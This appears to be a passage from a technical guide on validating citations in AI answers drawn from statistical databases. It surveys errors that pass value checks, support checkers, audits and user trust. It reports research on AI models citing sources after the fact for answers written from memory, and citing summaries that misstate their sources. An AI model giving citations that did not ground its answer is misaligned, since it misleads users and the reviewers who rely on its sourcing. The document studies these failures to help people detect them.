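A validator can confirm that a cited record exists and that the displayed value matches it. Every answer in the table below passes both checks but is wrong or misleading.

| Error | What the user reads | Cited | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | "Unemployment in Country A was 14.8% in 2025." | R3 | 14.8% is the rate for young people |
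| Wrong year | "Unemployment in Country A was 5.7% in 2025." | R1 | 5.7% is the rate for 2024 |
| Percent for points | "Unemployment in Country A rose 0.5 percent." | R2 − R1 | It rose 0.5 percentage points, or almost 9% |
| False cause | "Unemployment rose to 6.2% because the minimum wage went up." | R2 | No record gives a cause |
| Omitted record | "Country A's job market is healthy, with unemployment at only 6.2%." | R2 | The answer leaves out the rise since 2024 and the 14.8% among young people |
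| Wrong database entry | "Unemployment in Country A was 2.6% in 2025." | R2 | Someone typed 2.6 into the database instead of 6.2 |
| Misunderstood question | "About 770,000 people in Country A were unemployed in 2025." | R2, R5 | The user wanted to know how many adults had no job, which includes students and pensioners |

The false cause is probably the most harmful of these, because a reader who checks the 6.2% and finds it correct has some reason to trust the rest of the sentence. The omission is the hardest for code to detect, because a validator examines only the records an answer cites.

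When the database entry is wrong, the rule can also block a correct answer. If the model had read the correct 6.2% in the statistical office's press release and used it in a draft, the validator would have compared it with the stored 2.6 and blocked the draft.

Even when a database has no typing errors, a tool can also count the wrong thing. This happened with the assistant for company data whose model could only cite a tool result or request a formula. When users asked how many items were overdue, the model cited the right tool and field, and the reference resolved. But the tool counted everything past its due date, including items that staff had already finished or cancelled. No check on the model could have helped, because the error was in the tool's definition of "overdue". The developers fixed it by writing a single function that defines the term and having both the tool and the list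 of formulas call it.

Official statistics have the same problem on a larger scale. If Country A counted people on government training schemes as unemployed and Country B didn't, R2 and R4 would each be correct by its own definition, and the 0.5-point gap between them would mean very little.

### Why comparing values can't catch these errors

Let E(*s*) be the list of references and displayed values in a sentence *s*. A rule that reads nothing else works out its verdict from that list and the snapshot *D*:

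verdict(*s*) = V(E(*s*), *D*).

The rule gives the same verdict on any two sentences that have the same list. For example, "Unemployment in Country A rose to 6.2% in 2025" and "Unemployment in Country A fell to 6.2% in 2025", both citing R2, have the list (R2, 6.2). Only the first is true, so the rule must either let the false sentence through or block the true one.

Improving the check with a stricter match policy, a larger database or a signature on every record still leaves the two lists identical. Solatorio's soundness theorem, which guarantees that a matching record exists, holds for both sentences.

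### Reading more of the sentence

A rule can check more than references and values. Each record already has fields for what it measures, where, when and in what unit, and code can compare those fields with the words around the number. The sentence with the wrong year then fails because it has 2025 and R1 has 2024. "0.5 percent" fails because the difference between two percentages is in percentage points. The sentence citing R3 fails if the rule requires the word "youth" or "young" in any sentence that cites that record.

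This is worth doing, and it probably catches the mistakes that a model is most likely to make with a statistical database. But it is harder than it looks, because people don't repeat the place and year in every sentence. In "Unemployment there was half a point lower a year earlier", the code has to determine what "there" and "a year earlier" refer to. In "Country A, unlike Country B, had a rate of 6.2%", it has to determine which country the figure belongs to. An operator can make this easier by telling the model to put the place and year next to every figure and having the code reject sentences that lack them.

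A sentence can pass every check on the longer list (reference, value, place, year and unit) and still be wrong about the cause. "Unemployment in Country A rose to 6.2% in 2025 because the minimum wage went up" gets the same result from these checks as the same sentence with "although" in place of "because". Code could ban "because", but there are many other ways to suggest a cause. A language model could judge the whole sentence, but its judgment would not be a guarantee.

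Fixed templates go further. The model chooses the records and a template, and code writes the entire sentence:

> [Measure] in [place] was [value] in [year].

For a change over time, the code also chooses between "rose", "fell" and "was unchanged". The records and the template determine every word, so the same template and records can no longer produce sentences with different meanings. If the records are right and the template is well written, the sentence is true.

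| Error | Rule reads references and values | Rule also reads measure, place, year and unit | Code writes the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | Passes | Caught | Passes, but the text names the wrong measure |
| Wrong year | Passes | Caught | Passes, but the text names the wrong year |
| Percent for points | Passes | Caught | Can't occur |
| False cause | Passes | Passes | Can't occur |
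| Omitted record | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Wrong database entry | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Misunderstood question | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Templates don't control which record the model selects. If the model selects R3, the user will read "Youth unemployment rate in Country A was 14.8% in 2025", which is true but answers a different question.

With this restriction, the agent can no longer explain anything. That may be worth accepting for a public website that gives out single figures, but the agent would be close to useless to an analyst who wants to know why unemployment rose. A compromise is to print the figures from templates and put the model's commentary in a separate box marked as unchecked, though some readers will ignore the label.

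### DataGemma: the right figure and the right conclusion

DataGemma, an early Google project, shows how large the remaining errors can be. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) connected Gemma models to Data Commons, a public collection of more than 250 billion data points from sources such as the United Nations and national census bureaus. They tested two designs on 101 questions they wrote by hand, 96 of them about statistics.

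In the first design, the model answers with figures from memory and writes a short question next to each one, such as "What was the unemployment rate in Country A in 2025?" Code breaks the question into a measure, a place and any operation, such as a ranking. The code looks up the measure by similarity of meaning and the place by name, fits them into one of a fixed set of query templates, and fetches a number. The user sees the model's figure and the retrieved one together.

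| | Gemma 7B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics retrieved | 366 | 114 |
| Retrieved statistic was right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own figure was right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Data Commons returned the wrong statistic | 26.5% | 21.1% |
| Model's question didn't fit the figure | 7.1% | 7.0% |

Retrieval did far better than the models' memory, but two in five of the retrieved numbers still weren't right. Every retrieved number came from Data Commons, so a rule that only required numbers to come from the database would have accepted the wrong ones too.

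The last two rows give the causes that the researchers identified. The more common one was the search, which often returned something related when Data Commons had no data for the exact question, much as a search for unemployment might return R3 if R2 were missing. The two causes leave unexplained about 9 percentage points of the smaller model's errors and 13 points of the larger model's.

Many questions got no statistic. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that 23% to 24% got a response, but their own counts (366 of 793 questions and 114 of 407) give 46% and 28%. Questions went without a statistic mainly because Data Commons had no suitable dataset, which was the case for 30.0% of the smaller model's questions and 36.6% of the larger one's. Data Commons covered the United States much better than other countries.

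In the second design, a Gemma model turns the user's question into several simpler ones, code fetches whole tables from Data Commons, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the tables and writes the answer. The columns below show which Gemma model wrote the simpler questions.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted figures that were accurate | 98.6% of 210 | 98.9% of 190 |
| Inferences that were accurate | 71.9% of 82 | 76.4% of 123 |
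| Inferences that were incorrect | 6.1% | 19.5% |
| Inferences that the data didn't support | 22.0% | 4.1% |

One kind of incorrect inference was a top-five list that omitted a country that belonged in it. One unsupported inference was that a place with a median age of 35 had many young professionals and families. Gemini wrote the answers in both columns, so the different split between "incorrect" and "not supported" may partly reflect how the raters distinguished the two.

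Coverage was low here too. Only 24 of the 101 answers used statistics from Data Commons with the smaller Gemma model, and 29 with the larger one. But without the tables, Gemini gave statistics in 9% of its answers, and 39% of its 28 figures were accurate.

The second design's 99% measures how often Gemini correctly copied figures from the tables it received, while the first design's 58% also depends on the choice of statistic. The two percentages therefore don't show that the second design found the right data more often. An enforced rule could have raised the 99% to 100%, but it would not have prevented the wrong choices in the first design or the bad inferences in the second.

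These models are old and small by today's standards, and the team did most of the marking itself, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve with Data Commons. A better model should draw fewer bad inferences, but it can't do much about a search that returns a related statistic without warning. An operator should therefore make the search return nothing when no record fits the measure, place and year. Teixeira's 2026 test, which used a much newer model, suggests that turning a question into the right query is still difficult.

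### Legal research tools with linked citations

Most research on citation errors concerns text, where a citation points to a court decision, a web page or a medical paper. With text, too, it is much easier for a system to guarantee that the source exists than that it supports the sentence.

The legal research company LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its AI tool. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested that tool and two from its rival Thomson Reuters on 202 legal questions, registered in advance so that the researchers couldn't select those that made the tools look bad. Lawyers usually complain that chatbots invent cases, but the paper also counted as hallucinations false statements about the law and "misgrounded" answers, which are correct but cite a source that doesn't support them.

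Between March and May 2024, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on one in three. All three did better than GPT-4 without a legal database. Lexis+ AI answered the most questions accurately, at 65%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, partly because it could search only a limited set of in-house articles.

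Many of the errors would satisfy a rule that checks only whether the source exists:

- Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided.
- Lexis+ AI described an earlier ruling as good law and cited the very case that had overturned it.
- Asked about notable opinions by a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by a different judge.

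The second error resembles the wrong year in the five-record table, because the ruling had once been correct. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging every legal claim by whether its source supports it for the relevant jurisdiction and date, among other conditions. Checking jurisdiction and date is close to comparing the place and year fields of a record, but a court decision has no "value" field, so someone has to read it to find out what it decided.

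Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case. They suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the filter left the false statement in place and removed the citation, which was the reader's best chance of spotting the error.

Newer legal tools seem to be more accurate, but the evidence doesn't cover the same products. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared ChatGPT and three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with a group of lawyers on 200 questions. Alexi's press release on Business Wire reports 80% accuracy for Alexi and 71% for the lawyers. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the specialist tools scored higher than ChatGPT for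 basing their answers on proper authority. However, none of the market leaders took part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so Lexis and Westlaw have no newer scores to compare with their old ones.

In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with Westlaw's CoCounsel. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) mentions the case and warns that the 2024 study seems to describe older versions of the products. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research that found no consistent fall in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and found that GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.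 The tracker doesn't show that the tools are getting worse, because far more lawyers now use them and judges have learned to look for these errors.

### Medical answers and the pages they cite

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checked seven models' answers to 800 common medical questions. Its software, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements and has a language model judge whether the cited sources support each one. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements weren't supported by the cited sources, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

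Because a model did the judging, the researchers also had doctors review 110 statements that the software had flagged as unsupported. The doctors agreed with the software on 105 of them, according to the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024). This suggests that the software rarely flags a statement wrongly, but it doesn't show how many unsupported statements the software misses.

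The problem remains after two years of better models. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above the search results, for 3,611 health questions sent in September 2026. It estimates that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One answer advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

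The 56.7% includes a correction for mistakes by the checking software. On a sample of 100 statements, the software disagreed with human coders 19 times, and in 16 of those cases the humans thought the page did support the statement. The estimate is therefore rough. It also isn't evidence of a decline from GPT-4o's 70%, because the two studies used different questions and checkers.

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the text. An answer can be wrong because it closely follows a poor source, or right about something its source doesn't mention. So even when a citation rule produces a high share of supported statements, the answers still have to be checked for accuracy.

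Google's overview also cited nothing for 17.6% of high-risk questions, where readers most needed citations, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones. With an enforced citation rule, the system could at least have withheld those answers or marked them as unsourced.

Research agents also cite real scientific papers that don't fully support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined citations from three open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) answering biomedical research questions. Of 4,649 citations to papers that exist, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second model acting as judge put the share pointing to the wrong paper at 10.6%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Almost all of the cited papers existed, apart from some of GLM-5.1's, so a check for existence would have accepted nearly every citation.

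"Partly supported" covers mistakes that vary widely in seriousness. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its medical claims, and they sorted the claims that were not fully supported into four types. The table gives the counts for the 401 Opus 5 claims that had an accurate quotation but not full support.

| Shortfall | Example | Claims |
|---|---|---|
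| Unsupported addition | The claim gives a starting date for a treatment, but the quotation doesn't | 347 |
| Strength inflation | "Should" becomes "must" | 40 |
| Scope inflation | Advice for patients with diabetes becomes advice for all patients | 9 |
| Causal upgrade | An association becomes a cause | 5 |

The last three types change the source's meaning, and they made up 54 of the 645 claims with an accurate quotation, or about 8%. Scope inflation is the same kind of mistake in text as using R3 for the general unemployment rate, and a causal upgrade resembles the false cause in the table of errors. When the researchers changed the prompt to require quotations that support every point, most models improved, but a gap remained.

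Zhang and colleagues wrote their questions so that the guidelines would contain the answers. Real users also ask questions that the source can't answer, and a model is most likely to cite a passage for more than it says when answering those. If a mask forces the model to cite something, that citation will look just as valid as one that supports the answer.

### Citations added to an answer the model already held

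A cited document can support a sentence even if it had no influence on what the model wrote. For example, a model can write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite any document that mentions Berlin. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it.

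The researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents with citations. After the model had answered a question, they took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked again. The phrase alone isn't evidence for the answer, so the model shouldn't cite the altered document for it.

| Document that received the phrase | Share of tests in which the model cited it |
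|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had already cited for something else | 55% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". That figure is the share of doctored tests of the most favourable kind, not a rate for ordinary use. The test is also somewhat noisy, because a relevant document with the answer pasted onto it can look like real support. Some of the 57% may therefore come from carelessness rather than from the model looking for a source to back up an answer it remembered.

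In a follow-up, *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of its internal state from one run into the other to see which parts changed whether it started a citation. That depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected.

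If other models use the same shortcut, it would work poorly in a database of statistics. "Country A" appears in four of the five records, so matching the name would barely narrow the choice. But Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and van Dort and Heuss used short questions about single facts. Neither study gives a rate for current models, which may well choose citations more accurately.

A model can satisfy a citation rule and still be wrong if it starts with a number from memory and looks for a record that contains it. If it recalls unemployment in Country A as 5.7%, it can cite R1 or R4, and a check on values will pass both. Having code insert the number prevents this, because the model then has to choose a record by its description. The words around the number can still come from memory. A model trained on text that described Country A's economy as booming may write "only 6.2%",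 and the citation next to the figure will make "only" look sourced too.

### Citing a summary instead of the source

Long documents and conversations cost money to process, so many agents shorten them first. Some pick out the most relevant sentences. Others have a model write a summary and then treat the summary as the source, so a citation can match the summary perfectly even if the original doesn't support it.

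Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the difference on 944 general-knowledge questions. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered from full documents, extracted sentences and summaries, and cited the text it was given. An automatic checker scored the citations twice, once against the text the model was given and once against the original documents. A precision of 1 means every citation supports its statement.

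| What the model received | Precision against that text | Precision against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Extracted sentences | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Summaries | 0.86 | 0.12 |

A team that checked citations only against the summaries would think summarising had made its citations much better. The summaries are short and simple, so a model can easily write something that agrees with them. Mody calls this attribution laundering.

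The 0.12 probably overstates how bad the summaries were. They had no links to the original text, so the checker had to search for a supporting sentence. It considered only ten candidates, and one of them had to support the summary sentence on its own, so a fact combined from two sentences would have counted as unsupported. The checker found support for 41% of the summary sentences on average. A second checker gave similar results on 100 of the questions, 0.78 against 0.13, but no human checked a sample, and a larger model might do better.

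Agents that query databases can have the same problem during a long conversation. Suppose the software summarizes the history to save space and shortens the result for R3 to "Country A, 2025: unemployment 14.8%", dropping the word "youth". If the rule lets the model cite the summary, the false sentence "Unemployment in Country A was 14.8% in 2025" matches its source in every respect, including place, year and unit, so even the stricter checks will pass it.

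The extracted sentences avoided the gap because each one kept a label naming its source document. An operator can do the same by keeping record identifiers in every summary and allowing references only to records in the snapshot. The validator then compares the sentence with R3 itself, which still contains the word "youth". If a summary has lost its identifiers, the agent should query the database again before reporting the number.

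## Measuring the remaining errors and telling users about them

Code can't count the errors that pass its own checks, so people have to read a sample of the answers users received. The operator should then publish the error rate, because users tend to trust answers with citations and rarely open the cited sources.

### Auditing the numbers users received

An audit starts with a log of every number that reached a user, along with the question, the sentence, the cited record and the snapshot. The operator draws a random sample of, say, 300 numbers. Two reviewers answer three questions about each number without seeing each other's answers, and a third person settles disagreements.

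| Judgment | Question | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Record choice | Does the record cover the measure, place and year in the sentence? | "Unemployment in Country A was 14.8% in 2025", citing R3 |
| Wording | Is the rest of the sentence true? | "Unemployment in Country A fell to 6.2% in 2025", citing R2 |
| Relevance | Does the number answer the user's question? | "Youth unemployment in Country A was 14.8% in 2025", when the user asked about everyone |

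Separate judgments help the operator decide what to fix. Wrong records suggest a problem with the search or the record descriptions, while false wording is a reason to use more templates. Irrelevant numbers suggest that the agent misunderstands questions. A number that fails two judgments still counts as one error in the total.

Reviewers also need a rule for statements that no record can confirm or refute, such as an explanation of why unemployment rose. The simplest rule is to count them as errors unless the display labels them as unchecked commentary.

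A sample of numbers won't reveal everything misleading that can pass the rule. Reviewers also have to read some whole answers with the database open to find omissions, and compare some records with the statistical office's publications to find typing errors in the database. It's also worth sampling the numbers that the validator blocked to see how many were right.

The operator should always report coverage next to the error rate, because an agent can lower its error rate by answering only easy questions. Suppose version A gives a number for 95% of questions and 4% of those numbers are wrong, while version B gives one for 60% and 1% are wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, A gives 912 right numbers and 38 wrong ones, while B gives 594 right and 6 wrong but leaves 400 questions without a number.

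Leaving out coverage can reverse a comparison. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) tested a small fact-checking model before and after extra training. On one set of claims, the original model scored 95.3% and the trained one 93.2%. But the original model's score excluded 281 of the 750 cases, in which it gave no readable verdict. Counting those as failures lowers its score to about 60%, while the trained model, which always gave a verdict, stays at 93.2%.

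### What a sample of 300 can show

If reviewers check 300 numbers and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%. A system with error rate *p* produces 300 correct numbers in a row with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the upper 95% confidence bound is about 1%. For *n* numbers without an error, the bound is about 3/*n*, so an operator who wants to claim an error rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 numbers without an error.

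Six errors in 300 is 2%. For the uncertainty around a small percentage like this, the Wilson interval works well:

(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *q* is the share of errors in the sample and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *q* = 0.02 and *n* = 300, the interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. So if the next audit finds three errors instead of six, the system hasn't necessarily improved.

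A 2% error rate per number means a higher rate per answer. If errors are independent, an answer with ten numbers has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of containing at least one error. That chance would be about 9% at the low end of the interval and more than a third at the high end.

Errors probably aren't independent, though. An agent that picks the youth series by mistake may use it for all ten years in a table. If 2% of numbers are wrong, the share of ten-number answers containing an error could range from 2%, if every affected answer is wrong throughout, to 20%, if no answer has more than one error. The operator can measure that share directly by auditing whole answers.

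An operator also learns much less from 300 numbers clustered in 30 long answers than from 300 that each come from a different answer, and the formulas above would overstate the result's precision. Drawing the numbers at random from a large log mostly avoids this.

### Checkers that judge support

A support checker is a model that checks whether a passage supports a claim. It can check every answer, whereas people can read only a sample. It can detect, for example, that R2 contains nothing about the minimum wage.

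A support checker's verdict is an estimate, unlike a validator's comparison of two values. Whether a rate of 6.2% supports "the job market is healthy" is a matter of judgment, and two checkers can reach different verdicts. The operator therefore has to measure a checker's error rate by comparing its verdicts with human ones before relying on it.

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, show how much the choice of checker matters. They ran five checkers on the same answers from systems that summarise scientific papers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They also compared the checkers with human labels on 208 scientific claims, with these results for three of them:

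| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The strict checkers catch more bad citations but also reject most of the good ones. On 300 sentences from the systems' answers, these three checkers mostly agreed about which citations were supported, but one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged.

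An operator can't simply use the table to correct a checker's results on other data. AttrScore-3B wrongly rejected 10% of supported claims in this test, but it flagged as few as 3% of all citations in the systems' answers. That error rate must have been lower on those answers, so an operator has to test the checker on the agent's own output.

#### A guarantee and its condition

Goo and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee about how many unsupported citations a checker will catch. The checker scores each citation, with low scores meaning that support is unlikely, and flags those below a threshold. The operator uses a method called conformal prediction to set the threshold from examples that people have labelled as unsupported.

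Suppose there are 99 such examples. The operator sorts their scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 90th. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among them, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold. In general, with *n* examples and a share α that may slip through, the threshold is the score at position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

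where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee holds however good or bad the checker is, though a bad one will also flag many supported citations.

The condition is exchangeability, which means that new unsupported citations and the labelled ones must be like random draws from the same pool. Goo and colleagues set their threshold using passages from the right paper that didn't answer the question. These were easy to reject, with an average score of 0.20. Claims that people had labelled as unsupported in another dataset were harder to reject, with an average of 0.50, because the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim.

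The threshold set to catch 90% of the easy cases caught only 37% of the harder ones. Raising the target to 98% increased the catch rate on the harder cases to 61%. If 20 of 1,000 citations were unsupported, a 90% catch rate would miss two of them and a 37% catch rate would miss about 13. Setting the threshold with harder examples restores the guarantee but gives people more citations to review. The study's low review workload, with 2.5% to 6.1% of citations flagged, was measured at the threshold that missed most of the harder cases.

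For the five-record table, the labelled examples should therefore include near misses, such as sentences about general unemployment that cite R3. An operator can collect these from past audits. Pairing sentences with random records would be easier, but it would make the checker look much better than it is.

#### Why most flags can be false

When errors are rare, even a good checker's flags can be mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 numbers are wrong, and a checker catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the correct ones. It flags 18 wrong numbers and 49 correct ones, so almost three in four flags are false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check references in scientific papers, reports that most flags are false alarms at the error rates of real submissions. It recommends treating a flag as a reason for a person to check the reference, not as proof of an error.

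A model that rates whole answers may also reward citations it hasn't read. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that four model judges, which could not look up the cited sources, preferred answers with more varied citations, and more strongly than people did. An operator using a model as a judge should therefore give it the full record, including the description, place and year, along with the sentence.

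### How checkers handle altered numbers

These checkers are weak on numbers. In *NumPert* (2025), Aarnes and Setty took true claims from a fact-checking dataset, changed the numbers to make the claims false, and asked models to judge them against the evidence. Their 2026 study repeated the test with newer models and with Qwen3-8B, a small model that they trained on altered claims. The table shows how often three models recognised the altered claims as false.

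| What replaced the correct number | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Trained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong number with "about" | 93.5% | 92.7% | 95.7% |
| A wrong number in words | 86.4% | 86.1% | 96.3% |
| A wrong range | 92.0% | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| A random number | 89.2% | 90.1% | 99.5% |
| The same number with a minus sign | 33.3% | 39.2% | 98.1% |
| A row of # signs | 19.7% | 17.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 74.0% and the trained model 97.7%. GPT-5.4 Pro was better at spotting wrong numbers than its average suggests, because the row of # signs pulls it down. Many people would call a claim with a hidden number incomplete rather than false, and a validator would catch it immediately. The minus signs are more worrying, because growth of 0.4% is very different from growth of −0.4%, though the test included only about 50 such claims.

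Training helped most when the false number was close to the true one, which is encouraging for a database where the wrong answer is often 5.7 instead of 6.2. But when the claim stayed fixed and the number in the evidence changed, the trained model scored 78.4%, against 91.0% for the same model without the training. It accepted $24.9 million as support for "more than $25 million", apparently because the two figures were close. Training on both changes to the claim and changes to the evidence raised the score to about 98% on each.

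It's safer to have code do every comparison it can, including "more than" and "at least", and use the support checker only for the remaining words. These tests also gave the models the correct evidence, so the scores don't include the errors a checker would make when a search returns the wrong record.

### Whether readers check citations

Readers could catch some of the remaining errors if they opened the citations, but few do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with a Google AI Overview. The study counted only the first three sources, and many searches don't need checking, so 1% may understate how often people check answers that matter to them.

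Researchers open links more often. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports that users of one such tool clicked a link in at least 15% of its reports, though they may have clicked to read the papers rather than to check the citations.

Citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, which were either web pages on the topic or random pages from other people's questions. Answers with citations got higher ratings, but five citations raised ratings no more than one did. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones.

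The participants checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), where "checking" meant hovering the mouse over a citation to see its web address. When they checked random citations, their trust was about the same as for answers with no citations. People who checked also tended to trust the answer less, though they may have checked because they already had doubts.

In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search results to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. References increased trust by about as much when they were invented or broken as when they were valid. This differs from Ding and colleagues' result, perhaps because an invented reference on the right topic looks more convincing than a page about something else. The effect varied by search topic and was statistically significant for only three of the nine.

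Votes from real users are consistent with this. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes between pairs of chatbot answers. In a subset of about 800 conversations, preference rose with the number of supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.285) and almost as much with the number of irrelevant ones (0.273). This is a correlation, and a model judged which citations were relevant, so the near-equality is less certain than three decimal places would imply.

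An operator therefore can't judge the quality of citations by measuring trust or satisfaction. These experiments tested links to web pages, not records that code had checked. But a reader who trusts an answer because it has a link will probably trust one with a "verified" badge at least as much, including the parts that the badge doesn't cover.

#### Making checking easier

The way sources are displayed can encourage people to look at them. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared four ways of showing sources to people who were writing essays with a chatbot. Participants hovered over source cards far more often when the cards were in a sidebar or footer than when they had to hover over a citation or expand a list to see them, but they cited about the same number of sources with all four designs.

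In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. Both retrieved passages and model-written explanations made them faster than the documents alone, but the explanations also made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. This is a reason to print the record's description beside the number rather than a model's account of why the record is right. Even the description may only save users time, since people given linked references in SymGen's test worked faster but found no more errors.

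### Marking, flagging or withholding

An operator can mark the numbers that passed, flag those that didn't, or withhold anything unverified. Flagging alone is risky because readers may assume that anything unflagged is correct. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people a mix of true and false news headlines. When half of the false headlines had a warning, people rated those headlines as less accurate, and headlines without a warning as more accurate, than a control group did.

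Readers are partly right to trust a number more when it has no flag. Suppose 10% of numbers are wrong, and a perfect checker examines half of the numbers and flags the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 numbers, it flags 50, which leaves 50 wrong numbers among the other 950, an error rate of 5.3%. But readers can't tell whether an unflagged number passed the check or was never checked.

Marking the numbers that passed removes this confusion. In the same example, the 450 correct numbers that the checker examined would get a mark. The remaining 500 would have neither mark nor flag, and 10% of them would be wrong, the same share as before checking. In a second experiment on sharing headlines, Pennycook and colleagues similarly found that adding "true" labels eliminated the effect and even slightly reversed it. Headlines aren't statistics, but the same uncertainty arises whenever a display leaves some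 items unlabelled.

A mark can still mislead users if it implies too much, so "Matches our database", which describes the check, is better than "verified". If the agent withholds a number instead of marking it, it should give the reason, for example "The database has no unemployment rate for Country A in 2023." A review of user studies, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), notes that telling users that no source data exist can change what they do. The review adds that an organisation's chatbot is unlikely to say this unprompted. However, code that enforces a citation rule can detect a missing record and print the message every time.

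A public website should probably withhold unverified numbers and mark the rest as verified. If analysts see unverified numbers too, every number needs a label showing whether it was verified. Colouring text by the model's confidence is a poor substitute for these labels. Li and Aral found that it lowered trust even when the display also highlighted high-confidence text, and it would not show whether a number matches its record.

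### What to tell users

A general warning does little to reduce users' reliance on a model. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial in which medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much with the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as without it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain text, and advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced excessive reliance in some cases but generally didn't help people distinguish good advice from bad.

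Describing where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which such descriptions helped people find errors in three kinds of task. The evidence is thin, but an operator who has done an audit already knows which mistakes to describe. For the five-record table, the warning "may confuse youth unemployment with the general rate" is more useful than "may contain errors".

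A disclosure also may not protect the operator from liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that the review describes, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

The short version of the disclosure should appear next to the answer, since few people will open a separate page:

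> Figures marked "matches our database" agree with the records we held on 1 November 2026. We have not checked the explanation around them.

A link can lead to the full version. The audit results below are fictional, like the records.

> **About this assistant's figures**
>
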